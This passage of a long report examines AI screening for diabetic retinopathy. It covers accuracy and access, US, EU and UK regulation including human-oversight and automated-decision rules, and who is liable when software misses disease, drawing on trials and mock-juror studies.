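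Access also depends on what happens after the photograph is taken. Mass General Brigham put software-equipped cameras in 20 clinics over three years and has carried out just over 4,000 examinations. Armstrong reported that 18% were positive and that the software could read the images in 72%. That left more than 1,100 people without a usable result, more than had a positive one, and they still needed another test or an appointment. Before starting, his team confirmed that eye specialists would accept the referrals. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, a 2026 review, also identifies image quality and the capacity to see referred patients as important limits on this kind of screening.

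The case for autonomous grading is therefore strongest where there are no human graders but a hospital can treat the patients the software identifies. The Tanzanian referral hospital offers laser treatment and eye injections. Without treatment within reach, patients would learn they had a disease that nobody could treat. Where graders already work, a shortage elsewhere is no reason to remove them, and the software has to be compared with the service they provide.

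## What regulators require before a system may be used

In American clinics, EyeArt can issue a screening result by itself. NICE, which advises the British health service on new technology, describes EyeArt and two similar products as additions to standard grading. The difference lies in the intended use, which is the manufacturer's written statement of who uses the device, on which patients and for what purpose. Regulators judge a device against that statement, so it largely determines whether a clinician must take part.

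If the software's stated intended use is to detect disease on its own, the maker has to show that it does so accurately. If the stated use is to help a grader, the maker has to show how well graders decide with its help, and the instructions will normally leave the decision to them.

The intended use of IDx-DR does not require anyone to read the photographs. The decision summary from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reproduced in the consultancy Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, says that health care providers may use it "to automatically detect more than mild diabetic retinopathy". The warnings still leave the physician to review the result and advise the patient about referral. The FDA's press release, reprinted in Drug Discovery and Development's *FDA Permits Marketing of AI-based Device to Detect Certain Diabetes-related Eye Problems* (2018), described IDx-DR as the first authorised device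 to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image or results.

### The FDA's 2018 decision on IDx-DR

IDx applied in January 2018 through the De Novo route, which is for low- to moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on the market. The FDA granted the request three months later, creating a new device type, the "retinal diagnostic software device", in the middle of the three US risk classes. Every device of this type must meet the special controls listed in full in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The table pairs the main controls with the evidence IDx supplied.

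| Special control | What IDx supplied |
|---|---|
| Software documentation based on a hazard analysis | Descriptions of the algorithms, image requirements, cybersecurity and possible failures |
| Clinical accuracy under the expected conditions of use, with confidence intervals | The pivotal trial in primary care |
| Variation between operators and cameras | 24 people photographed ten times each, by three operators on two cameras |
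| A training programme for taking photographs | A four-hour course |
| Tests of how training affects users' performance | A test of whether new operators could get four good photographs from at least 80% of people |
| A protocol for software changes | Limits beyond which the company has to apply to the FDA again |
| Labelling | Accuracy figures, instructions, and warnings about image quality, other diseases and follow-up care |

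The special controls do not set a minimum sensitivity or specificity. They also do not specify whether a clinician reviews the result, so a product's autonomy depends on its intended use rather than its device type.

The FDA also limited which patients may be tested. As in the pivotal trial, IDx-DR is not for people with an earlier diagnosis of retinopathy or with symptoms such as floaters. According to the press release, it is also not for people who have had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye, or who have known macular oedema, radiation damage to the retina or a blocked retinal vein. Pregnant women should not have the test, because retinopathy can progress very rapidly in pregnancy. These exclusions leave some safety decisions to clinic staff, who have to ask about symptoms and history before taking a photograph.

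The FDA identified three main risks: false positives, false negatives and operators who fail to get adequate images. It considered false negatives the most serious, but judged that risk acceptable for two reasons. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later screening can find what an earlier one missed. Some patients with a false negative will see an eye specialist for their annual examination anyway.

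The second reason is weak for the patients who stand to gain most from the software. In the same press release, an FDA official justified the device partly on the grounds that about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor each year. The first reason is stronger, but it depends on the disease getting worse. In the repeat test, 23 of the 24 people had the same result every time, so repeating the test soon after a false negative would probably give another. A year later, the disease may have advanced enough for the software to detect it, if the patient comes back.

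### What later systems had to show

Once the FDA had created the device type, other makers could use a shorter route called 510(k), in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device* lists eight authorisations between April 2018 and July 2026, covering only four product names: IDx-DR, EyeArt, AEYE-DS and iPredict-DR.

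The newest of these systems, iHealthScreen's iPredict-DR, still needed a clinical trial even though it went through the 510(k) pathway. In clearing it, the FDA (2026) accepted a comparison with IDx-DR based on a prospective trial with 871 people in the main analysis. Three masked graders at the Wisconsin Reading Center again supplied the reference standard.

| | IDx-DR | iPredict-DR |
|---|---|---|
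| Camera in the intended use | Topcon NW400 | iCare DRSPlus |
| Operator training | Four hours | Up to half an hour |
| Referable cases detected | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 184 of 215 (85.6%) |
| Correct negatives | 556 of 621 (89.5%) | 602 of 656 (91.8%) |
| Same result on repeat photography | 99.6% | 94.7% with the same operator, 91% across three |

The two trials used different patients, so the table cannot show which system is more accurate, but it does illustrate the standard that a new product has to perform about as well as an old one. The 95% confidence interval for iPredict-DR's sensitivity extends down to 80.3%. The iPredict-DR trial counted people with ungradable reference images as positive, which could have lowered the measured sensitivity if the software gave some of them a negative result.

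iHealthScreen had to show only 80% agreement in repeatability testing. A system that just met this minimum could give one eye in five a different result when someone photographed it again. iHealthScreen's actual results were much better than the minimum, though worse than IDx-DR's. Part of the gap may come from differences in method, because the iPredict-DR study compared individual eyes and counted unreadable images as a third possible result, while the IDx-DR study compared patients and left out five unreadable image sets.

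The intended use also specifies the camera. The FDA first cleared AEYE-DS in 2022 and cleared it again in 2024, when it became the first fully autonomous system cleared for use with a handheld camera, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Clears AI Device for Portable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*. If a clinic uses an authorised system with a different camera, the evidence the FDA reviewed does not cover that use, and accuracy can vary greatly between cameras.

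### How software changes get approval

American regulation has three ways of handling a change to the software. One lets the maker approve and document the change under its own quality system, if it is too small to affect safety or effectiveness significantly. Another requires a new 510(k) for a larger change. Version 2.3 of IDx-DR went through this process in 2022, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*. Four of the eight authorisations went to products that already had one.

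The third way is to get changes approved in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency finalized in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, describes a plan that covers the changes the maker intends to make, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without another submission.

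The maker of a retinal grader could use such a plan to add a camera or retrain a detector, if the test results met limits agreed beforehand. The plan must keep the device within its intended use, so it could not turn an assistive product into an autonomous one. Improvements would reach patients sooner, but a clinic's software could then behave differently from the version in the published trial. The entry for iPredict-DR in FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows no authorised plan, so significant changes to that product still need a new application.

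The London evaluation tested EyeArt 3.0.0, but the latest EyeArt authorisation on the American list, from June 2023, is for version 2.2.0. Good results in London therefore do not automatically support using version 2.2.0 in an American clinic.

### FDA guidance in 2025 and 2026

In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians information or recommendations. Congress has exempted some of this software from device law. As the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images. Software that suggests a retinopathy grade therefore remains a medical device even if an ophthalmologist makes every decision. The researcher Bill Lotter expects the revision to have little effect on established kinds of image analysis (quoted in Carey, *LLMs in radiology may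 find opening in updated FDA guidance*).

The FDA's broader guidance on AI devices is still a draft. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, published in January 2025, covers what makers should submit and how they should manage a product over its lifetime. In October 2026 the agency listed the final version among its top priorities for the next 12 months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). For now, the special controls from 2018 are the binding rules specific to retinal graders.

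The FDA also wants to draft guidance on generative AI, which produces text or images. In August 2026 it asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices that use this technology (FDA, 2026). According to the law firm Covington (2026), the paper proposes assessing risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting autonomously, and by what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. This could matter for a future system that writes a report on the retina and books the referral. The paper does not cover software that only sorts photographs into fixed categories.

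### Device certification in the European Union

In the EU, independent organisations called notified bodies, designated by national governments, certify medical software, rather than a single European agency. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the maker of a retinal grader writes the product's intended purpose, assembles the clinical evidence and applies to one of these bodies. A certified product carries the CE mark and can be sold throughout the EU.

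The regulation has four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Under its Rule 11, software that supplies information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It moves to IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Retinopathy can cause permanent blindness, but this does not necessarily put every grading system in class III, because a screening result leads to an examination or another screening, not directly to treatment, and the disease usually progresses slowly.

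Under European guidance on the rule, the class also depends on what the software's output is used for. For a serious but not critical condition, software that diagnoses falls in class IIb, while software that aids diagnosis or finds early signs to guide the next step falls in class IIa. An autonomous grader could fit either description, so autonomy may raise the class but doesn't necessarily do so. Classes IIa, IIb and III all require a notified body.

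The EU's requirements for evidence are less specific than the FDA's. The maker must justify the amount and type of clinical evidence in light of the device's intended purpose, and the EU has no equivalent of the FDA's special controls for this type of product. The public also sees less of the reasoning, because the EU requires a published summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. A hospital comparing two CE-marked graders may have to ask the makers for evidence that the FDA would have published.

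Some older products are still on sale under certificates or declarations from the previous, less demanding directives. Many can stay on sale until the end of 2028, as long as the maker does not significantly change their design or purpose. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the CE mark alone which set of rules a product has met.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. Retinal grading software in class IIa or above is therefore covered, whether it works autonomously or assists a human grader.

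Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand the system's limits and notice when it is malfunctioning;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it;
- stop it safely.

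Whether an autonomous grader can meet the Act's oversight duty depends on whether oversight means reviewing each patient's result or supervising the system. The wording favours supervision. The Act ties oversight measures to the system's risks, autonomy and context, which would make little sense if it prohibited autonomous operation. It also requires two people to confirm a result when certain systems identify someone remotely from biometric data such as the face, but it sets no such requirement for medical results.

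However, the person overseeing the system must be able to override its output "in any particular situation", and another article requires the organisation using the system to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A nurse who cannot read retinal photographs can refuse to use the software or refer a worried patient to a specialist, but cannot tell when a negative result is wrong.

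A clinic could probably meet the duty by dividing the work. The nurse would check that the patient is eligible and respond to symptoms, and an eye specialist elsewhere would monitor results, read a sample of the photographs and have the power to suspend the software. A clinic without anyone in the specialist's role would have a much weaker case. Article 14 doesn't specify how large the sample should be or how quickly the specialist should respond.

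These duties do not yet apply. The Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, including medical devices. Systems on the market before the deadline are generally exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly, though the Act treats systems for public authorities separately.

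Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight, might never apply directly to retinal graders. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk duties would apply only through later rules under device law. Until lawmakers decide on the proposal, a manufacturer planning for 2028 cannot be sure what form the oversight duty will take, although the Medical Device Regulation applies throughout.

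### European limits on automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) regulates the organisation that makes the decision, regardless of the product's certification. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

A screening result is often solely automated, because a nurse who passes on the software's all-clear has not made a separate decision. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which treated a credit score as the decision if the lender relied heavily on it. European data protection authorities expect human involvement to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. Triage raises the same issue for negative results, even though people read all the positive ones.

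It is less clear whether the effect is significant enough. A false negative can delay sight-saving treatment, and GDPR guidance cites access to health services as an example of a significant effect. The effect is arguably smaller because a negative result only returns the patient to routine screening and does not stop anyone from asking for an examination. That argument is weaker where the screening result is the usual way to reach a specialist.

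If Article 22 applies, the clinic needs an exception. The general exceptions cover contracts, laws that authorise the decision, and explicit consent. The rule is stricter for health data, which includes retinal photographs and diabetes records. For such data, the clinic needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest and protects patients' rights. The usual legal ground for handling health data in medical care is not enough.

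Consent also has to be a real choice, so a clinic that relies on it should offer human grading or an eye examination to people who refuse. This could be difficult for a clinic that adopted the software because it had no graders. Clinics that rely on the contract or consent exceptions must also let patients obtain human intervention and contest the result, which requires someone who can read the photographs.

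### Lawful sale and national adoption in the United Kingdom

A company can lawfully sell a grader in the UK long before a national screening programme uses it. Great Britain's device rules, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces, are still based on the older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU regulation. Under the older rules, some diagnostic software can fall into the lowest risk class, which lets the maker declare its own compliance. Great Britain also accepts CE-marked devices, so many retinal graders are sold there under European certification.

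Compliance with device law establishes only that a product is acceptable for its stated purpose. Ministers and the screening programme decide whether AI should replace England's primary graders, and the UK National Screening Committee has not recommended that change.

The NICE briefing covers EyeArt, RetinaLyze and Retmarker, and draws on seven observational studies with images from 199,135 people. It gives a cost per patient of £0.35 to £1.73 for RetinaLyze and £0.86 to £3.02 for Retmarker, compared with £4.79 for manual screening. Despite these lower costs and evidence of saved labour, it includes a statement from the screening committee that the briefing should not be read as a recommendation for diabetic eye screening programmes.

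When an English health organisation installs clinical software, NHS safety standards also require the supplier to document the product's hazards and the organisation to assess them in its own workflow. For instance, a hospital using software to prompt its graders would have to consider automation bias, while one releasing negative results automatically would have to plan for disease that no grader sees.

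The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which covered automated decisions, with four new articles. The Act's main provisions on the subject took effect in February 2026. The new articles define a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. They generally allow such decisions if the organisation informs the people affected and lets them comment, get human intervention and contest the result.

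This relaxation does not apply to significant decisions that use health data. For those, an organisation still needs explicit consent, or a ground in law or contract together with a substantial public interest. The rules for a retinal grader are therefore close to the European ones. If England adopted triage, its screening programme would need to decide whether a negative result is a significant decision and, if so, which ground it relies on. The same question applies to Scotland's automated negative results.

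### Using a product in a different role

The three systems compare as follows. For triage, the rules on automated decisions in the first column apply to the negative results.

| | Autonomous grading | Assisted grading |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Evidence of the software's own accuracy in the expected setting, and the special controls | Device regulation still applies; the key evidence is how well clinicians decide with the software |
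| European Union | A notified body's certificate, possibly in a higher class; a legal ground for significant automated decisions; supervision by competent people under the AI Act | A notified body's certificate; the grader can provide much of the oversight, and the automated-decision rule does not apply if the review is meaningful |
| United Kingdom | Lawful sale, a local safety assessment, a legal ground for significant automated decisions, and national approval to replace programme graders | Lawful sale, a local safety assessment, and national approval to change the programme's grading pathway |

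A clinic can usually add human review to an autonomous product. The FDA regulates what manufacturers sell and claim, and generally leaves doctors free to decide how to use a lawful device with their own patients. The authorisation of IDx-DR does not stop a clinic from asking a specialist to review the images it grades as positive. However, the pivotal trial tested the software alone, so it does not show how accurate the software and specialist would be together. The software's cut-off for a positive result may also be poorly suited to use with specialist review.

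Running an assistive product without a grader is a much larger change. The software may give each patient the same category with or without a grader, which makes the change technically easy, but the maker may never have tested that category as a final result. An American doctor might be free to rely on it, but the maker could not promote that use without new authorisation. In the EU, an organisation that changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market can take on its manufacturer's legal obligations. The AI Act will also require organisations to follow the instructions for use. Whether a hospital's departure from those instructions amounts to a new intended purpose depends on the facts.

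Assistive software can also become autonomous in practice without anyone deciding to change its role. This can happen if a service's graders come to approve nearly every suggestion after a glance. The product's certificate stays the same because the maker's stated intended use is still for a grader to decide. But data protection law in the EU and UK depends on what the grader does, and routine approval may not count as meaningful involvement. The service could then be making solely automated decisions with a product that nobody has authorised for autonomous use.

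## Who is liable when disease is missed

Suppose a 60-year-old woman with diabetes has proliferative disease in her left eye when she goes for screening. The result is negative, and the clinic tells her to come back in a year. Seven months later, new vessels in the eye bleed, the retina detaches, and she loses the sight in that eye. Whom she can successfully sue depends on how the screening service used its software.

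In *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (2023), Abràmoff and four co-authors cited no decided case and wrote that real clarity would come only as courts decided lawsuits. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, most malpractice claims settle out of court and off the public record, so a lack of published judgments would not mean that no patient had made a claim. Anyone assessing this woman's case has to work from general legal rules, which a judge might apply differently.

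### What the patient has to prove

The most familiar claim is negligence. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes the same basic test in the United States and Germany: the defendant owed the patient a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the injury. A breach means falling below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent professional would have done in the circumstances. American juries usually hear experts hired by each side, while German courts routinely appoint their own.

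Competent graders sometimes miss active proliferative disease, as the London figures show, so a missed case is not automatically a breach. The woman would need an expert to testify that the signs in her photographs were too clear for a competent grader to overlook. Stored photographs make this easier to prove than many medical errors. But if the new vessels lay outside the photographed area, no reader of those images could have found them.

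Two other rules may give a patient more parties to sue. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for the negligence of its staff at work. Under product liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm it causes, usually without proof that the maker was careless. American courts have been reluctant to apply product liability to developers of healthcare software, according to *Behind the mask*, a review of AI in ophthalmology, so an American patient may have to prove that the developer was negligent.

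The table shows the most likely basis for a claim against each party.

| | Autonomous grading | Triage | Assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Defective or carelessly designed software | Defective or carelessly designed software | The same, but the maker will blame the grader's decision |
| Clinic or programme | Unsuitable patient, poor photography or failed follow-up | Poor choice of software, settings or checks | Negligence of the grader it employs, or unsafe working conditions |
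| Ordering doctor, if any | Ignored symptoms or exclusions | Ignored symptoms | Ignored symptoms |
| Grader | No grader took part | No grader saw her images | Missed signs that a competent grader would have seen |

### Whether earlier treatment would have saved her sight

Even with clear evidence of a careless mistake, the woman has to show that it caused her to lose the sight in that eye. The usual test is whether this is more likely than not.

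Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 of 100 people with eyes like hers would go blind in the eye if treatment started seven months late, and 12 if it started promptly. Prompt treatment would have saved the sight of 18 of the 30, or 60%, so her claim would probably succeed. If prompt treatment reduced the number only to 18, it would have saved the sight of 12 of the 30, or 40%, and her claim would probably fail, even though the delay had raised her risk considerably. A real court would also consider how advanced her disease was in the photographs. Some American states compensate patients for the lost chance itself, but English courts have generally refused to do so in medical negligence cases.

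The defendant can also argue that she would not have gone to the specialist. This is realistic, because many people who screen positive do not attend. Her best answer would be a record of keeping her other appointments.

Claims over less serious disease would be even harder to win. Most of the referable cases that software missed in London were early macular changes, and most of those patients were monitored rather than treated. Patients may be unable to prove that a delay in monitoring harmed them, so the number of successful claims would be a poor measure of how much disease a system misses.

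### When the software worked alone

Under autonomous grading, the family doctor who ordered the test did not read the photographs but was responsible for checking that the patient was suitable, asking about symptoms and acting on the result.

Abràmoff and his co-authors expect judges and juries to favour doctors who follow rigorously validated autonomous software. They rely partly on a scheme by legal scholars that lists eight combinations of software advice and doctor's response. The doctor might be liable in only two of them, when they reject correct advice that recommends standard care or follow wrong advice that recommends non-standard care. The scheme fits treatment advice better than a missed diagnosis. Screening again in a year is standard after a negative result, but wrong for someone with proliferative disease. A doctor who relied on a false negative and saw no other sign of the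 disease would probably fall outside both combinations.

*Behind the mask* makes the harsher prediction that a clinician who follows a wrong recommendation is likely to be liable, because software is a tool under the clinician's control and is not part of the usual standard of care. Neither reason fits this case well. A family doctor cannot check the software's reading, and Abramoff and colleagues note that the American Diabetes Association has included autonomous retinal screening in its standards of care.

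The doctor's position would be much worse if the woman had mentioned floaters. IDx-DR's labelling excludes people with that symptom, and a competent doctor would have sent her for an eye examination whatever the software reported. The clinic could also be liable if a poorly trained operator took the photographs or if staff skipped the questions about symptoms and eye history.

The woman could argue that the maker developed the software carelessly. Abràmoff and his co-authors give the example of a company that fails to keep its test images separate from its training images, which can make software look more accurate than it is. She could also argue that the maker set the cut-off too high. The maker would reply that a lower cut-off would have sent more healthy people to specialists, and that it had disclosed the software's sensitivity.

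That defence is weaker for proliferative disease than for milder disease. IDx-DR flagged all 16 people with proliferative disease in its pivotal trial, so failing to flag obvious new vessels would look more like a fault than an ordinary error. But 16 cases are too few to show that such misses are rare, since they are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 20%.

*AI in Cardiac Imaging*, a British review, warns that patients may struggle to prove that an algorithm caused their injury, because its decisions are hard to explain. It suggests that courts may come to prefer a rule that treats the error itself as evidence of fault and requires the maker to rebut the claim. In retinal screening, an expert can often show from the photographs that the software was wrong, but it is much harder to show that careless design caused the error without the maker's records.

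### The maker's promise to accept liability

Abràmoff argues that the maker of an autonomous system should be liable for its errors. "We see liability as essential," he said at an AMA meeting reported by Robeznieks in *Why health care AI can’t replace medicine’s human component*. He reasons that a doctor is liable for a diagnosis, so a company whose software claims to do a specialist's job should be liable too.

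There is a good practical argument for holding the maker liable for missed disease. The maker chooses the cut-off, controls updates and can learn about errors from many clinics, so it is better placed than a family doctor to prevent the next error. But this liability could also distort the design, because a maker that pays for missed cases but not for needless referrals has a reason to lower the cut-off until specialists have more referrals than they can handle.

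The AMA similarly holds that developers of autonomous systems "must accept this liability" when harm arises directly from system failure or misdiagnosis, according to the policy text reprinted in its *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026). It says developers should carry suitable insurance and put the commitment in their agreements with users. It also holds that doctors should not be liable for a product's performance if they had no reason to know of concerns about its quality or safety. The AMA represents doctors, whose liability this policy would reduce, and it cannot bind courts or software companies.

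The AMA's policy also does not endorse autonomous grading. It wants a qualified human to be able to intervene in medical decisions, with few exceptions, and defines that person as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. Most family doctors could not grade retinal photographs, so they would not qualify. In June 2026 the AMA adopted further policies that describe AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker.

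Digital Diagnostics has publicly accepted liability as the maker of its system. Robeznieks reports that the company, then called IDx, was aligned with the AMA's liability policy, and the company welcomed the policy as a sign that its work was on the right track. Abràmoff's slide presentation, *The Intersection of Health and Innovation*, lists "medical liability with the creator" among the product's features, alongside accuracy and speed. According to *Introducing Artificial Intelligence Training in Medical Education*, the system carried malpractice and liability insurance soon after its launch.

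The company has a commercial interest in this position, because a promise to accept liability removes one of a doctor's main reasons for refusing the product and supports the claim that no specialist needs to check the result. Abràmoff disclosed in the presentation that he is a founder and investor, and Digital Diagnostics (2023) promoted the liability paper he co-wrote. The argument may still be right, and a company that accepts liability for its results has a financial reason to make them accurate.

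The value of a maker's promise to accept liability depends on the customer's contract. Abràmoff and his co-authors write that makers may try to cap their total liability to a hospital, or require the hospital to cover harm that is the hospital's own fault. A company can therefore accept liability in public and still limit what it pays. The promise also does not stop a patient from suing the clinic. At best, the clinic can recover the damages from the maker, if the maker or its insurer can pay.

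Abràmoff's position also has conditions. According to the review *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms*, he and his colleagues hold makers liable when a clinic uses the product properly and on label, and the provider responsible for using it properly. The table applies those conditions to several ways the woman's screening could have gone wrong.

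| What happened | Would the maker's promise probably apply? |
|---|---|
| The software cleared good photographs of a suitable patient | Yes |
| The software graded photographs that were too poor to read | Probably, because the quality check is part of the product, but the maker might blame the operator |
| The software rejected the photographs and staff treated the result as normal | No |
| The woman had floaters or earlier laser treatment | No, because the label excludes her |
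| The clinic used a camera outside the intended use | No |
| The new vessels lay outside the photographed area | Doubtful, because the software may have read the images correctly |
| The software found disease but nobody arranged a referral | No |

These exclusions matter because screening fails more often through missed follow-up than through missed disease. If 120 of 1,000 people tested have referable disease, software with 87% sensitivity will miss about 16 of them. If the patients it flags attend follow-up at the 64% rate seen in the ACCESS trial, about 37 of the 104 it correctly identifies will not see an eye care professional within six months. Some will have decided not to go, which may be nobody's legal fault. But if the clinic failed to make or follow up a referral, the maker's promise would not help.

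### When triage released the result

If AI triage in a national screening programme misses a woman's disease, no human grader sees her photographs. Her claim would therefore be against the programme and the AI's maker, not a grader.

*Potential legal issues arising from the use of artificial intelligence*, a British article, frames the question in a negligence claim as whether a reasonable health professional would have relied on the software's information in the same way. Under triage, the programme relies on the software when it decides to release negative results without human review, so no professional makes that judgement for the individual patient. A court would therefore look at whether the programme had good evidence for its choice of software and cut-off, and whether it checked for missed disease afterwards.

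Scotland's programme could cite more than a decade of use in its defence. An English service that introduced triage on its own initiative would find that decision harder to defend, because the UK National Screening Committee does not yet recommend triage. On the London images, the systems flagged between 95.8% and 99.5% of proliferative disease, and a programme that bought one of the less sensitive ones would have to show that the workload saved justified the lower sensitivity.

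Liability is hardest to settle when the programme had good reason to adopt the software. In London, EyeArt flagged 99.4% of proliferative cases, while primary graders recorded some retinopathy in 98.4%. A programme could reasonably conclude that switching to EyeArt would reduce missed cases. A woman whose new vessels the software missed might still prove that any competent grader would have seen them, and that she would have kept her sight under human grading. A court that judged only the programme's decision to adopt the software could find no negligence.

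If the software also met the legal standard for a safe product, she would get nothing from either defendant. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* uses the term "accountability gap" for the problem that arises when a doctor is no longer directly involved. A programme could close the gap by agreeing in advance to compensate patients for clear misses without requiring proof of fault. It would pay for cases that bring no compensation today, but it would know roughly how many to expect.

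### When a grader signed off

In the assisted case, the software suggested "no disease" and a grader agreed. This looks like the simplest claim because a person made the decision. If a competent grader would have seen the new vessels, this grader was probably negligent, and the employer would normally pay the damages. The grader could still face retraining, suspension or professional discipline.

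Abràmoff and his colleagues leave liability for assistive software with clinicians, arguing that they can evaluate its output independently. That may not be true in practice, because graders may have only seconds for each image and are prone to automation bias. If the screening programme set that pace because it expected the software to speed up reading, the grader is blamed for a decision that the pace made worse. The maker also has a reason to call its product assistive, because the label makes the grader more likely to be blamed when something goes wrong.

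The AMA's policy offers a partial remedy. Under that policy, whoever mandates the use of AI should be liable when the mandate prevents people from reducing the risk. A programme that required graders to use the software and gave them too little time to disagree would therefore be responsible for the result. Graders should still bear some responsibility, because graders and software together are safer than software alone only if the graders look carefully.

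### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested whether following software's advice protects a doctor from liability. About 2,000 American adults, acting as mock jurors, each read one version of a story in which software recommended a standard or non-standard dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7, where a higher score means a lower risk of liability.

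Tacconelli and colleagues later repeated the experiment with new American participants, German adults and German doctors. The table gives the average ratings.

| Participants | Accepted standard advice | Rejected standard advice | Accepted non-standard advice | Rejected non-standard advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
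| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints one of the German doctors' ratings as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

All four groups judged doctors more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. Rejecting non-standard advice gave doctors no clear protection, even though it meant giving the usual treatment. Tacconelli and colleagues describe the American results as a replication, but the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points to 0.7. Public attitudes may have changed, or the samples may have differed. Either way, the original experiment probably overstates the penalty a doctor would face now.

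Missing disease on a scan is closer to a retinal screening error than choosing the wrong chemotherapy dose is. In an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, more than 1,300 people considered cases in which a radiologist missed a bleed on a brain scan or an abnormality in the chest. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports how often participants sided with the patient.

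| What participants learned about the brain scan | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed, but the radiologist did not | Nearly 75% |

In the woman's case, the grader and the software both missed the disease, so the grader would probably get slightly more sympathy than one who had worked alone. A grader who had dismissed a correct warning would be blamed much more. Bernstein attributes this to a belief that AI is always right, which is why information about its errors helped the radiologist.

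Workflow matters too. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the same group gave 282 people a case in which AI correctly flagged a brain scan but the radiologist found nothing. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's answer, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist had read it both before and after. The experiment cannot separate the effect of reading twice from that of reading first without AI. Either way, graders who record their own grade before seeing the AI's would have some legal protection as well as evidence of an independent reading.

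These results suggest that the law may discourage useful disagreement with the software. Dismissing false alarms saves patients unnecessary appointments, but a reviewer who mistakenly dismisses a true positive can expect little sympathy in court. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," said Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, according to Penn State. Reviewers who fear this will confirm more of the software's flags, which weakens the main reason for having them check positives.

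Patients may also receive some of the blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 Americans divided fault among the victim, the user, the organisation that deployed an AI system and the system itself. About a third put some blame on the AI. When they learned that it was not a legal person and could not bear fault, they often moved that blame to the victim and the user. A similar shift in a screening case could reduce the compensation of a woman who had waited a few days before reporting floaters. The experiment used generative AI rather than screening software and, like the other experiments, did not reproduce a full trial.

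### The European Union's new product liability rules

Patients in the European Union will soon find it easier to claim against the maker of an AI grading system. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and counts software as a product. That includes cloud software, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). A patient would have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless.

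Under wording corrected in May 2026, the revised EU product liability directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The old rules still cover earlier products, even if the injury happens later. A retinal grader already on sale by then would stay under the old rules at first, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a substantial modification or update could bring it under the new ones.

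Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December, and many were late preparing. Jones Day reports that only Hungary had adopted its legislation by June 2026. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Delays matter because patients generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company.

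Where the new rules apply, they help most with proof. If the woman presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose what it holds. This could include the software's version and cut-off, the quality score for her photographs and the results of tests on similar eyes. The court must presume a defect in any of three situations:

- the maker fails to disclose the evidence;
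- the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

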